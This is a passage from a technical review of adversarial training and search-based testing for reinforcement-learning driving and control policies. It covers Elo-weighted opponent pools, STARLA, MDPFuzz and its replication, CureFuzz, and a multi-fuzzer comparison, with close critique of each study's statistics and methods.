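expected score = 1 / (1 + e^((opponent's rating − own rating) / ζ))

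new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected score)

with a result of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant ζ sets how much a rating difference matters, and K sets how far one episode can move a rating. Kulkarni and colleagues don't publish either value. With ζ = 174, close to the scale used in chess, an adversary rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.76 against an ego vehicle rated 1,000. If K is 32, a collision raises its rating by about 8 points and an episode without one lowers it by about 24, because the adversary was the favourite.

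The chance of drawing an opponent is proportional to its expected score raised to a power β, so that the ego vehicle spends more training time on difficult opponents. Suppose the ego vehicle is rated 1,000 and the pool contains opponents rated 800, 1,000 and 1,200. With β = 2, the ego vehicle meets the strongest in about 65% of episodes and the weakest in about 7%.

### Forgetting earlier adversaries

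Kulkarni and colleagues then tested every version of the ego vehicle against every adversary from the same scheme, with 100 episodes per pair. These are the collision rates when each side trained only against the latest opponent:

| Ego vehicle | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Adversary 4 | Adversary 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86% | 79% | 36% | 28% | 69% | 60% |
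| After cycle 1 | 40% | 87% | 61% | 64% | 38% | 58% |
| After cycle 2 | 32% | 29% | 67% | 17% | 21% | 33% |
| After cycle 3 | 66% | 75% | 32% | 70% | 50% | 59% |
| After cycle 4 | 83% | 80% | 74% | 17% | 77% | 66% |
| After cycle 5 | 62% | 58% | 61% | 58% | 20% | 52% |

The final ego vehicle crashes in 20% of episodes against adversary 5, which it has just trained with, but in 58% to 62% against the four older adversaries. It had done much better against some of them earlier in training. After cycle 2, for example, it crashed in 29% of episodes against adversary 2.

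These differences are too large to be sampling error. For a rate measured over 100 episodes, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way at 20% and about 10 at 60%. Smaller differences in the table, such as 58% against 62%, could be sampling error.

The adversaries also forget. The first one hits the original ego vehicle in 86% of episodes, but the fourth hits it in only 28%. Later adversaries are therefore not necessarily stronger, and a low collision rate against the newest one is poor evidence that the ego vehicle has become safer. Averaged over all five adversaries, the ego vehicle from cycle 2 performs best in this scheme, so keeping only the latest version would have meant discarding a better one.

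*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same risk in training OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2. An agent can forget how to play against a variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its latest predecessor. In driving, if an adversary always cuts in from the left, training against it does not reward the ego vehicle for handling a car braking ahead. Training can overwrite that skill because it changes the network weights the skill depends on.

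The Dota 2 agents played 20% of their games against older versions to reduce this risk. Results from other games are mixed. In simulated sumo wrestling, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) found that training against the latest opponent gave the worst performance. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current opponent worked slightly better in a card game, and suggests that training against old opponents wastes a limited training budget on mistakes the agent no longer makes. The benefit of including old opponents may therefore depend on how long training lasts and how much the opponents differ.

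### How much the uniform pool helped

The mean collision rates for all three schemes are:

| Ego vehicle | Latest opponent | Uniform pool | Elo-weighted pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| After cycle 1 | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| After cycle 2 | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| After cycle 3 | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| After cycle 4 | 66% | 33% | 48% |
| After cycle 5 | 52% | 38% | 58% |

The paper's headline result is that retraining reduces the ego vehicle's collision rate by 26%. This is the drop in percentage points for the uniform pool, where the mean rate fell from 64% to 38%. The relative reduction is about 41%, so the headline figure understates the improvement.

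Most of the improvement came in the first cycle, however, which brought the mean down to 43%. The next four cycles together lowered it by another 5 points. Each mean is based on 500 episodes, so the difference between two means has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the later improvement could easily be chance.

The early drop is not evidence that training against varied adversaries helps, because each pool has only one member in the first cycle and all three schemes are identical. The tests also use later adversaries, which differ between schemes. Under the latest-opponent scheme, adversary 2 trained only against the ego vehicle from cycle 1 and hit it in 87% of episodes. Under the uniform scheme, adversary 2 also trained against the original ego vehicle, and it hit the cycle 1 ego vehicle in only 38% of episodes. Much of the uniform pool's apparent advantage at this stage may therefore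 come from less specialised attacks.

This affects the whole comparison, because Kulkarni and colleagues test each scheme only against its own adversaries. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), driving policies tested on situations from several generators similarly tended to do best on those from the generator they had trained with. Testing the three final ego vehicles against all 15 adversaries would take 4,500 episodes, far fewer than the training took.

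Nobody trained a new adversary against any of the final ego vehicles. In the latest-opponent scheme, each new adversary hit the ego vehicle it had trained against in 67% to 87% of episodes, with no clear downward trend, so a sixth would probably have hit its opponent about as often. For the uniform pool, training a new adversary against the final ego vehicle alone would show whether the 38% reflects better driving or weaker attacks.

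The Elo-weighted pool did not prevent forgetting. Its final ego vehicle crashed in 92% of episodes against adversary 2, and its mean of 58% is no better than the original's 56%. This may be because an Elo rating combines results against many opponents and can fail to reflect which ones are hardest for the current ego vehicle. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, instead weights each past opponent by the square root of the current agent's loss rate against it. Under that rule, an ego vehicle that crashes in 92% of episodes against adversary 2 and 26% against adversary 5 would meet adversary 2 nearly twice as often as adversary 5. But adversary 2 already had the highest average collision rate of the five in the Elo scheme, so its rating was probably high too, and the 92% may be the result of an unlucky training run.

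It is hard to tell, because Kulkarni and colleagues report only one series of five cycles for each scheme. The first cycle gives some idea of how much the results of identical training can vary. After that cycle, the ego vehicle's collision rate against adversary 1 was 40%, 32% and 24% in the three schemes. The largest difference, 16 points, is slightly more than test sampling would usually produce between two such rates. Mei and colleagues ran retraining experiments with continuous controls that show why repeated runs matter. In one comparison, the crash rate was 18.65% ± 2.70% after training on replayed traffic and 15.95% ± 1.30% after ordinary adversarial training, a difference no larger than the first spread.

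None of the retrained ego vehicles came close to the 0% reached after retraining in the lead-car experiment. The positions of the adversaries may explain this. An ego vehicle driving at minimum speed won't hit a lead car that can't go any slower, but it is easier to hit from behind. Some of the remaining collisions may also be unavoidable, for instance when the adversary starts alongside and swerves immediately. Kulkarni and colleagues don't separate the results by starting position or report the ego vehicle's speed, so what caused the remaining collisions is unknown.

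### Two studies with one round of retraining

Sharif and Marijan's *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* tested learned policies that drive from camera images. Two cars under test and one adversary meet at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. Each car has nine discrete actions that combine steering, throttle and braking, so its policy chooses control inputs rather than manoeuvres.

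Sharif and Marijan trained two adversaries. One earned most of its reward from collisions, along with smaller amounts for speed and for leaving its lane or the road. Doreste and colleagues' description of it as rewarded only for collisions is therefore not quite accurate. The other adversary had the same reward without the collision term. They then retrained the two cars against each adversary separately. The error rates for collisions with other cars, averaged over 50 episodes, were:

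| Adversary | Car under test | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision-seeking | 1 | 19% | 26% |
| Collision-seeking | 2 | 10% | 39% |
| Off-road | 1 | 55% | 8% |
| Off-road | 2 | 40% | 7% |

Without an adversary, both cars had an error rate of zero. Retraining against the off-road adversary worked very well, but retraining against the collision-seeking one made collisions more common. Sharif and Marijan think the cars usually couldn't escape a deliberate collision and so had little to learn from it. If that is right, filtering out unavoidable collisions would improve retraining as well as testing. The rates measure errors within each episode, not the share of episodes with a crash, so they can't be compared directly with those from CRASH. The study also lacks a test with a normally driving third car, which would show how much of the harm came from the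 attack rather than from a busier junction.

Srinivasan and colleagues used a setting closer to CRASH. They used PPO to train an ego vehicle with the usual five meta-actions, then trained an adversary against it, and finally trained a new ego policy among adversarial cars. The adversary earns 1 if only the ego vehicle collides, 0.5 if both do and −1 if only the adversary does. This favours forcing the ego vehicle into another vehicle, although ramming it still earns half the reward.

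On average over 100 simulations on a three-lane road with adversarial traffic, the retrained policy earned more reward and lasted longer than the original. These measures overlap because a car that lasts longer has more time to collect reward. The result suggests that one round of retraining helped against the adversaries used in training. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report collision rates, and the result doesn't show whether the retrained car would survive a new adversary trained against it.

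## Genetic search guided by the policy's own action values

Each CRASH adversary trained for about 400,000 episodes. A tester who can read the policy's Q-values may need far fewer. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) introduced STARLA, which cuts up recorded episodes, recombines the pieces and uses Q-values to decide which pieces fit together. They tested it on two small control tasks and used highway driving only as an illustration.

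In Cart-Pole, a DQN pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it for up to 200 steps. In Mountain Car, a DQN accelerates an underpowered car left or right, or lets it coast, to rock it back and forth until it gets out of a valley. STARLA needs each policy's Q-values and some of its training episodes, but not its network weights.

### Functional faults and reward faults

A functional fault is an episode that reaches a state, such as a collision, that breaks a safety requirement. A reward fault is an episode whose total reward falls below a chosen threshold. In the highway illustration, a car that drives at 25 mph throughout commits a reward fault without endangering anyone, while a car that speeds and then crashes may still earn a fairly high total reward. The ego vehicle that learned to stay at 20 m/s in the lead-car experiment had no functional faults, but with a high enough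 threshold, all its episodes would count as reward faults.

STARLA searches only for functional faults. In Cart-Pole, a functional fault occurs when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track; letting the pole fall doesn't count. In Mountain Car, it occurs when the car crosses the left edge. The Cart-Pole policy earns one point for each step with the pole upright, so if the cart runs off the track, the policy loses only the points it would have earned afterwards. This helps explain why the tested policy ran off the track in about a third of random episodes.

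### Grouping states by their Q-values

The Cart-Pole data contained about 250,000 different states, so exact states rarely recur from one episode to the next. STARLA therefore groups them. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number and d is the bin width. Take two invented highway states, A and B:

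| Manoeuvre | Q-value in A | Q-value in B | Bins at width 1 | Bins at width 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane left | 6.3 | 6.4 | 7 and 7 | 13 and 13 |
| Idle | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9 and 9 | 17 and 18 |
| Lane right | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 |
| Faster | 7.4 | 7.3 | 8 and 8 | 15 and 15 |
| Slower | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8 and 8 | 16 and 16 |

At width 1, A and B share a group. At width 0.5 they separate, because a difference in one manoeuvre is enough.

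A simpler rule, matching any two values less than 1 apart, wouldn't divide the states into separate groups. For example, 7.2 matches 8.0 and 8.0 matches 8.8, but 7.2 doesn't match 8.8. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most approximate groupings have this problem. Bins avoid it, but they separate close values such as 7.99 and 8.01.

The method relies on having few discrete actions because each additional action multiplies the number of possible groups. With 20 bins per action, two actions give 400 possible groups, three give 8,000 and five give 3.2 million. In practice, far fewer groups occur because the Q-values of different manoeuvres tend to rise and fall together. If nearly every state had its own group, episodes would have nothing in common to learn from. With continuous steering, there is no finite list of Q-values to compare.

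The policy can pick different actions within a group, although Zolfagharian and colleagues state that it always picks the same one. Suppose idle and slower have Q-values of 8.2 and 8.6 in one state and 8.6 and 8.2 in another, while the other three manoeuvres have lower Q-values that are the same in both states. At width 1 the two states share a group, but the policy slows down in the first and idles in the second.

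### Recognising failed episodes

The next step is to train a classifier that estimates the probability that an episode contains a functional fault. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its input lists which groups the episode visited, but not how often or in what order.

For Cart-Pole, the data consisted of 1,500 episodes of the finished policy from random starts and 611 from its training, with later training episodes more likely to be included. Of these 2,111 episodes, 733 contained a functional fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the classifier on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest:

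| Bin width | Number of groups | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 5 | 134 | 84% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

A classifier that labeled every episode safe would also score about 63%, so the classifier learned nothing from the narrowest bins. Very wide bins group safe and dangerous states together.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the classifier receives complete episodes, including the last few steps before the cart leaves the track, so it mostly has to recognise a fault that has already happened.

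On Mountain Car, the classifier reached 99% accuracy with 93 groups at a bin width of 500. A single bin of that width should hold every accurate Q-value, because the policy loses one point per step for at most 200 steps, and even with another 200 points off for crossing the left edge, no episode should score below about −400. Yet the study counted nine groups even at a width of 10,000. Two bins for each of three actions would give at most eight groups, so at least one action needed three bins, and its Q-values must have spanned more than 10,000. Unless the code rescaled them, these Q-values were very inaccurate estimates of reward, but the classifier still worked. The grouping apparently needs Q-values that differ between safe and dangerous situations, even if they are meaningless as estimates of reward.

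### The same grouping on a highway policy

*SMARLA*, a follow-up by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), applied the grouping and the classifier to a highway DQN with the usual five manoeuvres. SMARLA is a monitor that warns of a coming collision while the car drives, and uses no genetic search. In his thesis, Zolfagharian (2024) presents the two methods as complementary, with STARLA for testing before deployment and SMARLA for use afterwards.

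The monitor has to predict failures from the groups visited so far, which is harder than classifying finished episodes. A bin width of 0.2 reduced the 115,730 different states in the highway data to 136 groups. After training on 4,000 episodes, 222 of them with collisions, SMARLA predicted 40 of the 59 collisions in 1,000 new episodes. It also raised 46 false alarms, so roughly half its warnings were wrong. Warnings came about three steps before the crash on average. In Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, it predicted every violation.

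The reward in this experiment probably helped the grouping. The penalty for a collision was 10 points, while speed and keeping right added at most 0.5 per step. With the simulator's usual rescaling, the reward for every step without a crash is about 0.95 to 1, so the Q-values mostly reflect how long the car is likely to drive without crashing. With the default collision penalty of 1, the range is 0.67 to 1, and a low Q-value could mean either danger or slow driving. The grouping might therefore work worse on a policy trained with the default reward.

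### Splicing, mutating and replaying episodes

STARLA's search is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of episodes, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this for up to ten generations. Crossover works as follows:

1. Pick an episode, favouring those with better scores, and choose a random step in it.
2. Find another episode that visits the same group at some point.
3. Swap everything after those two points, which gives two new episodes.

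If the cart drifts right and recovers in one episode, and in another passes through the same group of states before leaving the track, an offspring can combine the beginning of the first episode with the ending of the second. STARLA doesn't simulate these offspring during the search, which saves a lot of computation. It does simulate mutated episodes, in which it slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole, and runs the policy from there. Each search simulated only about 130 of these.

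Three scores guide the search, and lower is better for each:

- the episode's total reward
- one minus the classifier's probability of a functional fault
- the average gap between the probabilities of the chosen action and the runner-up

The last score favours episodes in which another action's value was close to that of the chosen action, because a small mutation can then change what the policy does. Q-value criticality does the opposite and favours large gaps between action values.

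The algorithm keeps the best episodes for each score separately and archives any episode that passes at least one threshold. For Cart-Pole, the thresholds are a reward of 70, a fault probability of 95% and a gap of 0.04. An archived episode may not contain a functional fault, because a pole that falls after 50 steps also produces a low reward. Zolfagharian and colleagues don't report a search with any of the scores removed, so it is unclear which scores help.

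A spliced episode may be impossible, so STARLA replays the final episodes in the simulator. If the policy chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA replaces the policy's observation with the recorded state. If the policy then chooses the recorded action, the replay continues. Otherwise, STARLA discards the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues call the remaining episodes valid, meaning that the policy can reproduce them. A valid episode may still contain a fault that even a better policy could not have avoided.

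Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the replacement because real sensors are noisy and the two states were usually similar. The cosine distance between them was below 0.25 in 94% of the Cart-Pole deviations and 99% of the Mountain Car ones. But cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, and in Mountain Car the position is numerically much larger than the speed. A car at position −1.0 rolling right at 0.05 and a car at −0.3 rolling left at 0.05 are on opposite slopes and moving towards each other, yet their cosine distance is about 0.02. Some of the counted faults may therefore depend on badly wrong observations. They describe deviations as infrequent but don't say how many there were.

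### A modest lead over random testing

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the search 20 times on each task and compared it with random testing on the same number of simulated episodes. One version of the comparison does not count the 1,500 random episodes that start the search, as if the policy's supplier had already run them. The other includes them in STARLA's episode count and includes their faults in its total.

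| Task | Starting episodes | Budget (episodes) | Faults, STARLA | Faults, random | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The Mann-Whitney test gave p-values far below 0.01 in all four cases. However, Zolfagharian and colleagues drew the 100 samples for random testing with replacement from one pool of episodes, so drawing more would lower the p-values further without any new testing.

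STARLA's lead is small given how well the classifier scored. In Mountain Car, about one in six of the episodes STARLA simulated ended in a confirmed fault, compared with 13% for random testing. Either most of the spliced episodes could not be reproduced, or the archive contained many that were merely low in reward or uncertain, but the study doesn't report how many episodes fell into each group.

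Random testing could also catch up quickly. At its own failure rate, it would need about 1,800 more Cart-Pole episodes to find the missing 578 faults. Those episodes would probably take a few minutes to simulate, while one STARLA search took 89 minutes. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing may do better where simulation is fast, and argue that their method is meant for computationally intensive simulators.

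Both policies fail fairly often, though, and guided search should be most useful when failures are rare. If a policy failed once in 1,000 episodes, the 1,500 starting episodes would contain one or two failures, too few to train a classifier. STARLA could take more failures from training, but those come from earlier, worse versions of the policy. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) also question whether reward is a good guide for testing well-trained agents.

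The fault counts also include many near-repeats, because many offspring can share the same faulty ending. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) criticise STARLA and similar methods for maximising the number of faults regardless of what they reveal. They propose sorting episodes by how the policy behaved and keeping the lowest-reward episode in each category.

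STARLA gives some help in interpreting the faults it finds. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate faulty episodes from safe ones and read rules off them. One Cart-Pole rule describes a cart near the right edge with the pole leaning right, where the policy can save the pole only by driving off the track. The rules had a median precision of 98.75% in Cart-Pole, so almost every episode they flagged was faulty. But all the faulty episodes came from STARLA and all the safe ones from random runs, so the trees may partly have learned to tell spliced episodes from ordinary ones. Near-copies of the same fault could also appear in both the training and test data, which would inflate the measured precision.

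### What a move to traffic would require

Crossover is the main obstacle. A Cart-Pole state is four numbers, so two states in the same group are often physically close. A highway state includes several other cars, and very different arrangements can produce the same five Q-value bins. Suppose the car ahead is 25 metres away at 25 m/s in one episode, and 45 metres away at 20 m/s in another. If an offspring joins the first episode to the second, the lead car has to jump 20 metres forward and instantly lose 5 m/s. Every other car has to jump as well, including those outside the policy's observation.

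Replay wouldn't fix this, because the simulator would start with the traffic from only one episode. Its background vehicles would keep reacting to the ego vehicle, so the traffic from the other episode would never appear. STARLA's replacement step would then give the policy observations of cars that aren't there. A crash under those conditions would be very weak evidence of how the policy drives with working sensors.

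A tester could also require the cars' positions and speeds to match at a join, but such matches would be rare. If each of five nearby cars matched closely enough one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would match once in 100,000 attempts.

It would be safer to recombine the simulator's inputs, such as starting positions and the background vehicles' manoeuvres. Humeniuk and colleagues' genetic search already does this with one adversary's actions. The simulator can run every offspring, but the tester has to run each one to learn its outcome, so the computation that STARLA saves is lost. Mutation would carry over more easily. The tester could restore a saved simulator state, move one car by a metre, check that no cars overlap and let the policy drive on.

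Another option is to search only over an episode's starting configuration. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella train a classifier on the environment configurations in which the agent passed or failed during its training, then use it to predict failures without running the agent. Because a configuration has no earlier steps to splice together, the tester can set it up in the simulator and check whether the predicted failure occurs.

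## Fuzzing the starting situation, and what replication found

A fuzzer can also search over starting configurations, and it needs neither Q-values nor a classifier. Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that makes small random changes to an input, runs the program on the result, and keeps promising inputs for further changes. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applied it to policies for driving, aircraft and games. The method changes only the starting state, such as the position and angle of each car, and the simulator produces everything that follows. The tester needs to see the resulting states and the total reward, but can treat the policy as a black box.

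Pang and colleagues look for collisions rather than odd decisions, because a driving policy can recover from most odd decisions. They ran a policy in the CARLA simulator for 10 seconds at 10 frames a second and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. None of the 1,000 runs ended in a collision when they forced the steering in one frame in 100, but 11.5% did when they forced it in half the frames. A policy that decides once a second has less chance to recover, because it is committed to a wrong lane change for ten times as long.

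### How MDPFuzz picks a starting state

The search goes as follows:

1. Sample starting states at random for two hours, run the policy from each, and record the total reward.
2. Shift each starting state slightly and run the policy again. The state's sensitivity is the change in total reward divided by the size of the shift.
3. Pick a starting state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
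4. Change it at random by a small amount, check that the result is legal, and run the policy.
5. If the run ends in a crash, save the new starting state as a failure. If not, add it to the pool when its total reward is lower than that of the state it came from, or when the run passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
6. Go back to step 3 until 12 hours have passed.

Suppose moving one car by half a metre lowers the total reward from 20 to 17. The sensitivity is then 3 / 0.5 = 6. If the other two starting states in the pool have sensitivities of 1 and 3, the search picks this state with a probability of 60% and the other two with probabilities of 10% and 30%.

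The algorithm measures each sensitivity only once, using a single random shift. If a car would crash after starting slightly further left, but the shift moved it right, the search may rarely return to that starting state. A shift that raises the reward by 3 also counts as much as one that lowers it by 3.

### Estimating how familiar a run is

A search that follows only low rewards can keep finding variations of one failure. Pang and colleagues therefore estimate how closely each run resembles earlier ones, using the probability density of its sequence of states:

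density = p(s₀) · [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] · [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] · …

Each fraction estimates how likely the next state is given the current one. Two Gaussian mixture models supply the densities, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. A Gaussian mixture model is a weighted sum of bell curves, and fitting it to past runs puts the curves where those runs spent most of their time. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, a new run has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the search keeps its starting state and updates the models. After the update, similar runs have a density of about 0.048, so they no longer count as unfamiliar.

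The mixture models are used to save time. Comparing a new run directly with 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds, while using the models took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many runs came before.

In 12 hours, the search found an average of 162 crashes for a CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning and 88 for one trained to imitate an expert. It also found 136 collisions for a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X for avoiding other aircraft. It found 81 collisions in Coop Navi, where several agents share a space, and 124 falls for a simulated two-legged robot. Without the familiarity estimate, it found fewer failures on every task.

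Pang and colleagues included no random baseline, but the sampling in step 1 provides a rough one. Two hours of sampling produced one crash for the reinforcement-learning CARLA policy, while fuzzing produced about 27 every two hours. At least half of the sampling runs go to measuring sensitivity, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

They describe all the failures as avoidable. In CARLA, the ego vehicle starts at rest and the other vehicles won't cause a crash, so the ego vehicle can always stay safe by not moving. This is a weak standard for a driving policy, since a car that never moves would pass every test.

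### Bugs in the published code

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, went through the original code, reran it, and then wrote their own version from the published algorithm. They found several faults in the original:

- In Coop Navi, the pool stored references to starting states instead of copies. The simulator then overwrote them, so the search was mutating the final states of earlier runs.
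- The same task never used the shifted state when measuring sensitivity. With the storage bug fixed, every sensitivity would have been zero.
- In the walking task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.
- The version without the familiarity estimate existed for only one task, and even there the code calculated the estimate and then ignored it.

The familiarity formula was different too. The code capped every fraction at 1, as if densities were probabilities, but a density can exceed 1. Multiplying many densities gives extreme results. The product over 100 transitions is about 0.00003 if each has a density of 0.9, and about 14,000 if each has a density of 1.1. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would also change the product enormously. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to either zero or infinity, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

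When they reran the original code with the bugs fixed, the version without the familiarity estimate found more failures on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. On Coop Navi, they could reproduce the published ranking only by leaving at least one of the bugs in place, which suggests that Pang and colleagues' original experiment had the bugs too.

The version without the estimate also ran faster. On every task except CARLA, it completed as many tests in under 6 hours as full MDPFuzz did in 12. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect the original comparison missed this because its simpler version still ran the slow calculation.

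### Seven tasks and a random baseline

Mazouni and Gotlieb tested the new implementation on the four original tasks and three more: Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Taxi (collecting and delivering a passenger on a grid). They compared full MDPFuzz, MDPFuzz without the familiarity estimate, and random testing. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, which for the two fuzzers included 1,000 used for sampling.

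Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks, so mutating sensitive starting states seems to help. The familiarity estimate doesn't seem to help, because the version without it found at least as many failures on every task. That version found 33% more in CARLA and nearly three times as many on ACAS Xu, though its ACAS Xu results varied a lot between runs. None of the 20 other mixture model settings tried justified using the models.

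The slow calculation can't explain this result, because every method had the same number of tests. The reason may be that an unfamiliar run enters the pool even if its reward has gone up. When the density is close to zero for most runs, the pool fills with safe starting states and the search spends its tests on them. When the density is close to infinity, almost nothing counts as unfamiliar, so the two versions behave alike.

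The estimate also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where simulating traffic takes so long that the extra calculation makes little difference.

On Lunar Lander, all three methods found about the same number of failures. The starting state is two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of an initial push, so Mazouni and Gotlieb could map the failures by testing 4 million evenly spaced pushes. The failures were clearly concentrated in some regions, which a guided search should have exploited. Fuzzing is most needed when failures are rare, but it had no visible benefit on this task, which was the hardest and had a failure rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, 5,000 random tests should produce about 25 failures, give or take 5, so the comparison could have missed a small advantage.

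### Using curiosity to find new situations

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaced the mixture models with a measure of novelty that takes less computation. Their fuzzer, CureFuzz, uses two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction is poor for unusual states and improves as similar ones recur. If the fixed network outputs 0.7 for a new state and the predictor outputs 0.2, the squared error is 0.25. After many similar states, the predictor might output 0.65, and the error falls to 0.0025. The novelty of a run is the average error over its states.

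CureFuzz selects starting states in proportion to

e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

where r is the total reward, i is the novelty, and d is how far apart two runs end after a small change to the start. The constants α, β and γ set the balance. A starting state can therefore get a high score for low reward, for novelty or for unpredictable consequences.

In 12 hours, CureFuzz found 295 crashes for the reinforcement-learning CARLA policy, compared with 120 for MDPFuzz. It found 268 against 183 on ACAS Xu, and 658 against 126 for the walking robot. However, He and colleagues ran MDPFuzz using Pang and colleagues' published code, which has a slow familiarity estimate. On ACAS Xu, MDPFuzz's own calculations took 0.231 seconds per test and CureFuzz's took 0.005, so CureFuzz had time for many more tests. He and colleagues did not compare CureFuzz with random testing or with MDPFuzz without the estimate.

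Removing the curiosity score from CureFuzz reduced the crashes it found from 295 to 46 for the CARLA policy and from 658 to 367 for the robot. This is better evidence that novelty helps, because both versions are fast. But for the robot, CureFuzz without curiosity still found almost three times as many failures as MDPFuzz, which means that much of its lead on that task came from something other than curiosity.

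To count kinds of crash, He and colleagues divided each dimension of the state space into bins and counted the grid cells that contained a crash. With 5 bins per dimension, CureFuzz found 10 kinds for the CARLA policy and MDPFuzz found 9. With 100 bins, the counts were 89 and 30. The size of CureFuzz's lead therefore depends heavily on the number of bins, and the grid doesn't show whether two crashes have the same cause.

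### Five fuzzers and random testing on the same policies

Kang, You and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, random testing, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz and QDFuzz in five 12-hour trials each. G-Model generates new starting states with a diffusion model. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it looks too much like earlier ones. QDFuzz searches for low-reward runs in many categories of behaviour, an idea that Mazouni and colleagues had proposed in response to STARLA.

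Kang and colleagues chose policies that seldom fail. In 1,000 random starts, the failure rate was 1.1% for a DQN on MountainCar (the underpowered car in a valley), 1.6% for the walking robot and 7.2% for Roach, a CARLA driving policy. The study counts a MountainCar run as a crash if the car doesn't reach the top within 200 steps, and a Roach run as a crash if the vehicle collides or doesn't reach its destination in time, so some crashes are only slow progress.

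To exclude impossible situations, they ran a second, separately trained policy from each starting state and counted the tested policy's failure as valid only if the second policy succeeded. The second policies failed in 0%, 0% and 2.5% of random starts on the three tasks. As with Mei and colleagues' expert driver, a failure by the second policy does not prove the situation impossible, so the check discards some situations that a third policy might handle.

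In traffic, the second policy may also succeed because the other cars behaved differently. Mazouni and Gotlieb note that CARLA picks some vehicles' directions at junctions at random, and that testers can't fully control this. If the tested policy has five manoeuvres, the second policy should be limited to the same five.

The table gives the average number of valid crashes, with the number of tests per crash in brackets.

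| Method | MountainCar | Walking robot | CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 5,731 (109) | 8,026 (55) | 157 (15) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (76) | 11,945 (30) | 291 (7) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (83) | 1,000 (87) | 140 (16) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (204) | 1,050 (96) | 188 (13) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (83) | 97 (76) | 77 (27) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (83) | 7,330 (18) | 195 (11) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks. On MountainCar, it found only 2% more than random testing, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. In CARLA, it found 85% more on average, but its results varied so much (a standard deviation of 55% of the mean) that five runs are too few to establish the size of the lead. The lead was clearest on the walking robot, where it found 49% more crashes.

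Kang and colleagues credit MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. That helps explain why it beat CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz on the two simpler tasks. Random testing was even faster, running 627,000 tests on MountainCar to MDPFuzz's 446,000, but MDPFuzz beat it because a larger share of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash.

CureFuzz did worse than random testing on every task, perhaps partly because it discards starting states from its pool aggressively. On the two simpler tasks, it ran out of starting states before the 12 hours were up. In all five runs on the walking robot, it found exactly 1,000 crashes, the same as the number of starting states it began with. We would expect this if each starting state could produce only one crash before CureFuzz dropped it.

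### Does this contradict the replication?

The strong result for MDPFuzz doesn't show that the familiarity estimate works, because Kang and colleagues don't say whether they turned it on. They cite the replication's finding that simpler versions often do better and say that they therefore used an "updated version" of MDPFuzz. The replicators' software can run with or without the estimate, according to PyPI's *Replicate of MDPFuzz*.

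The test counts suggest that the estimate was switched off. MDPFuzz completed 71% as many tests as random testing on MountainCar and 81% as many on the walking robot. In the replication, the estimate more than doubled the running time on tasks like these, so with it switched on we would expect fewer than half as many tests as random testing. Kang and colleagues also describe the method's guidance as lightweight and contrast it with methods that spend a lot of time calculating coverage.

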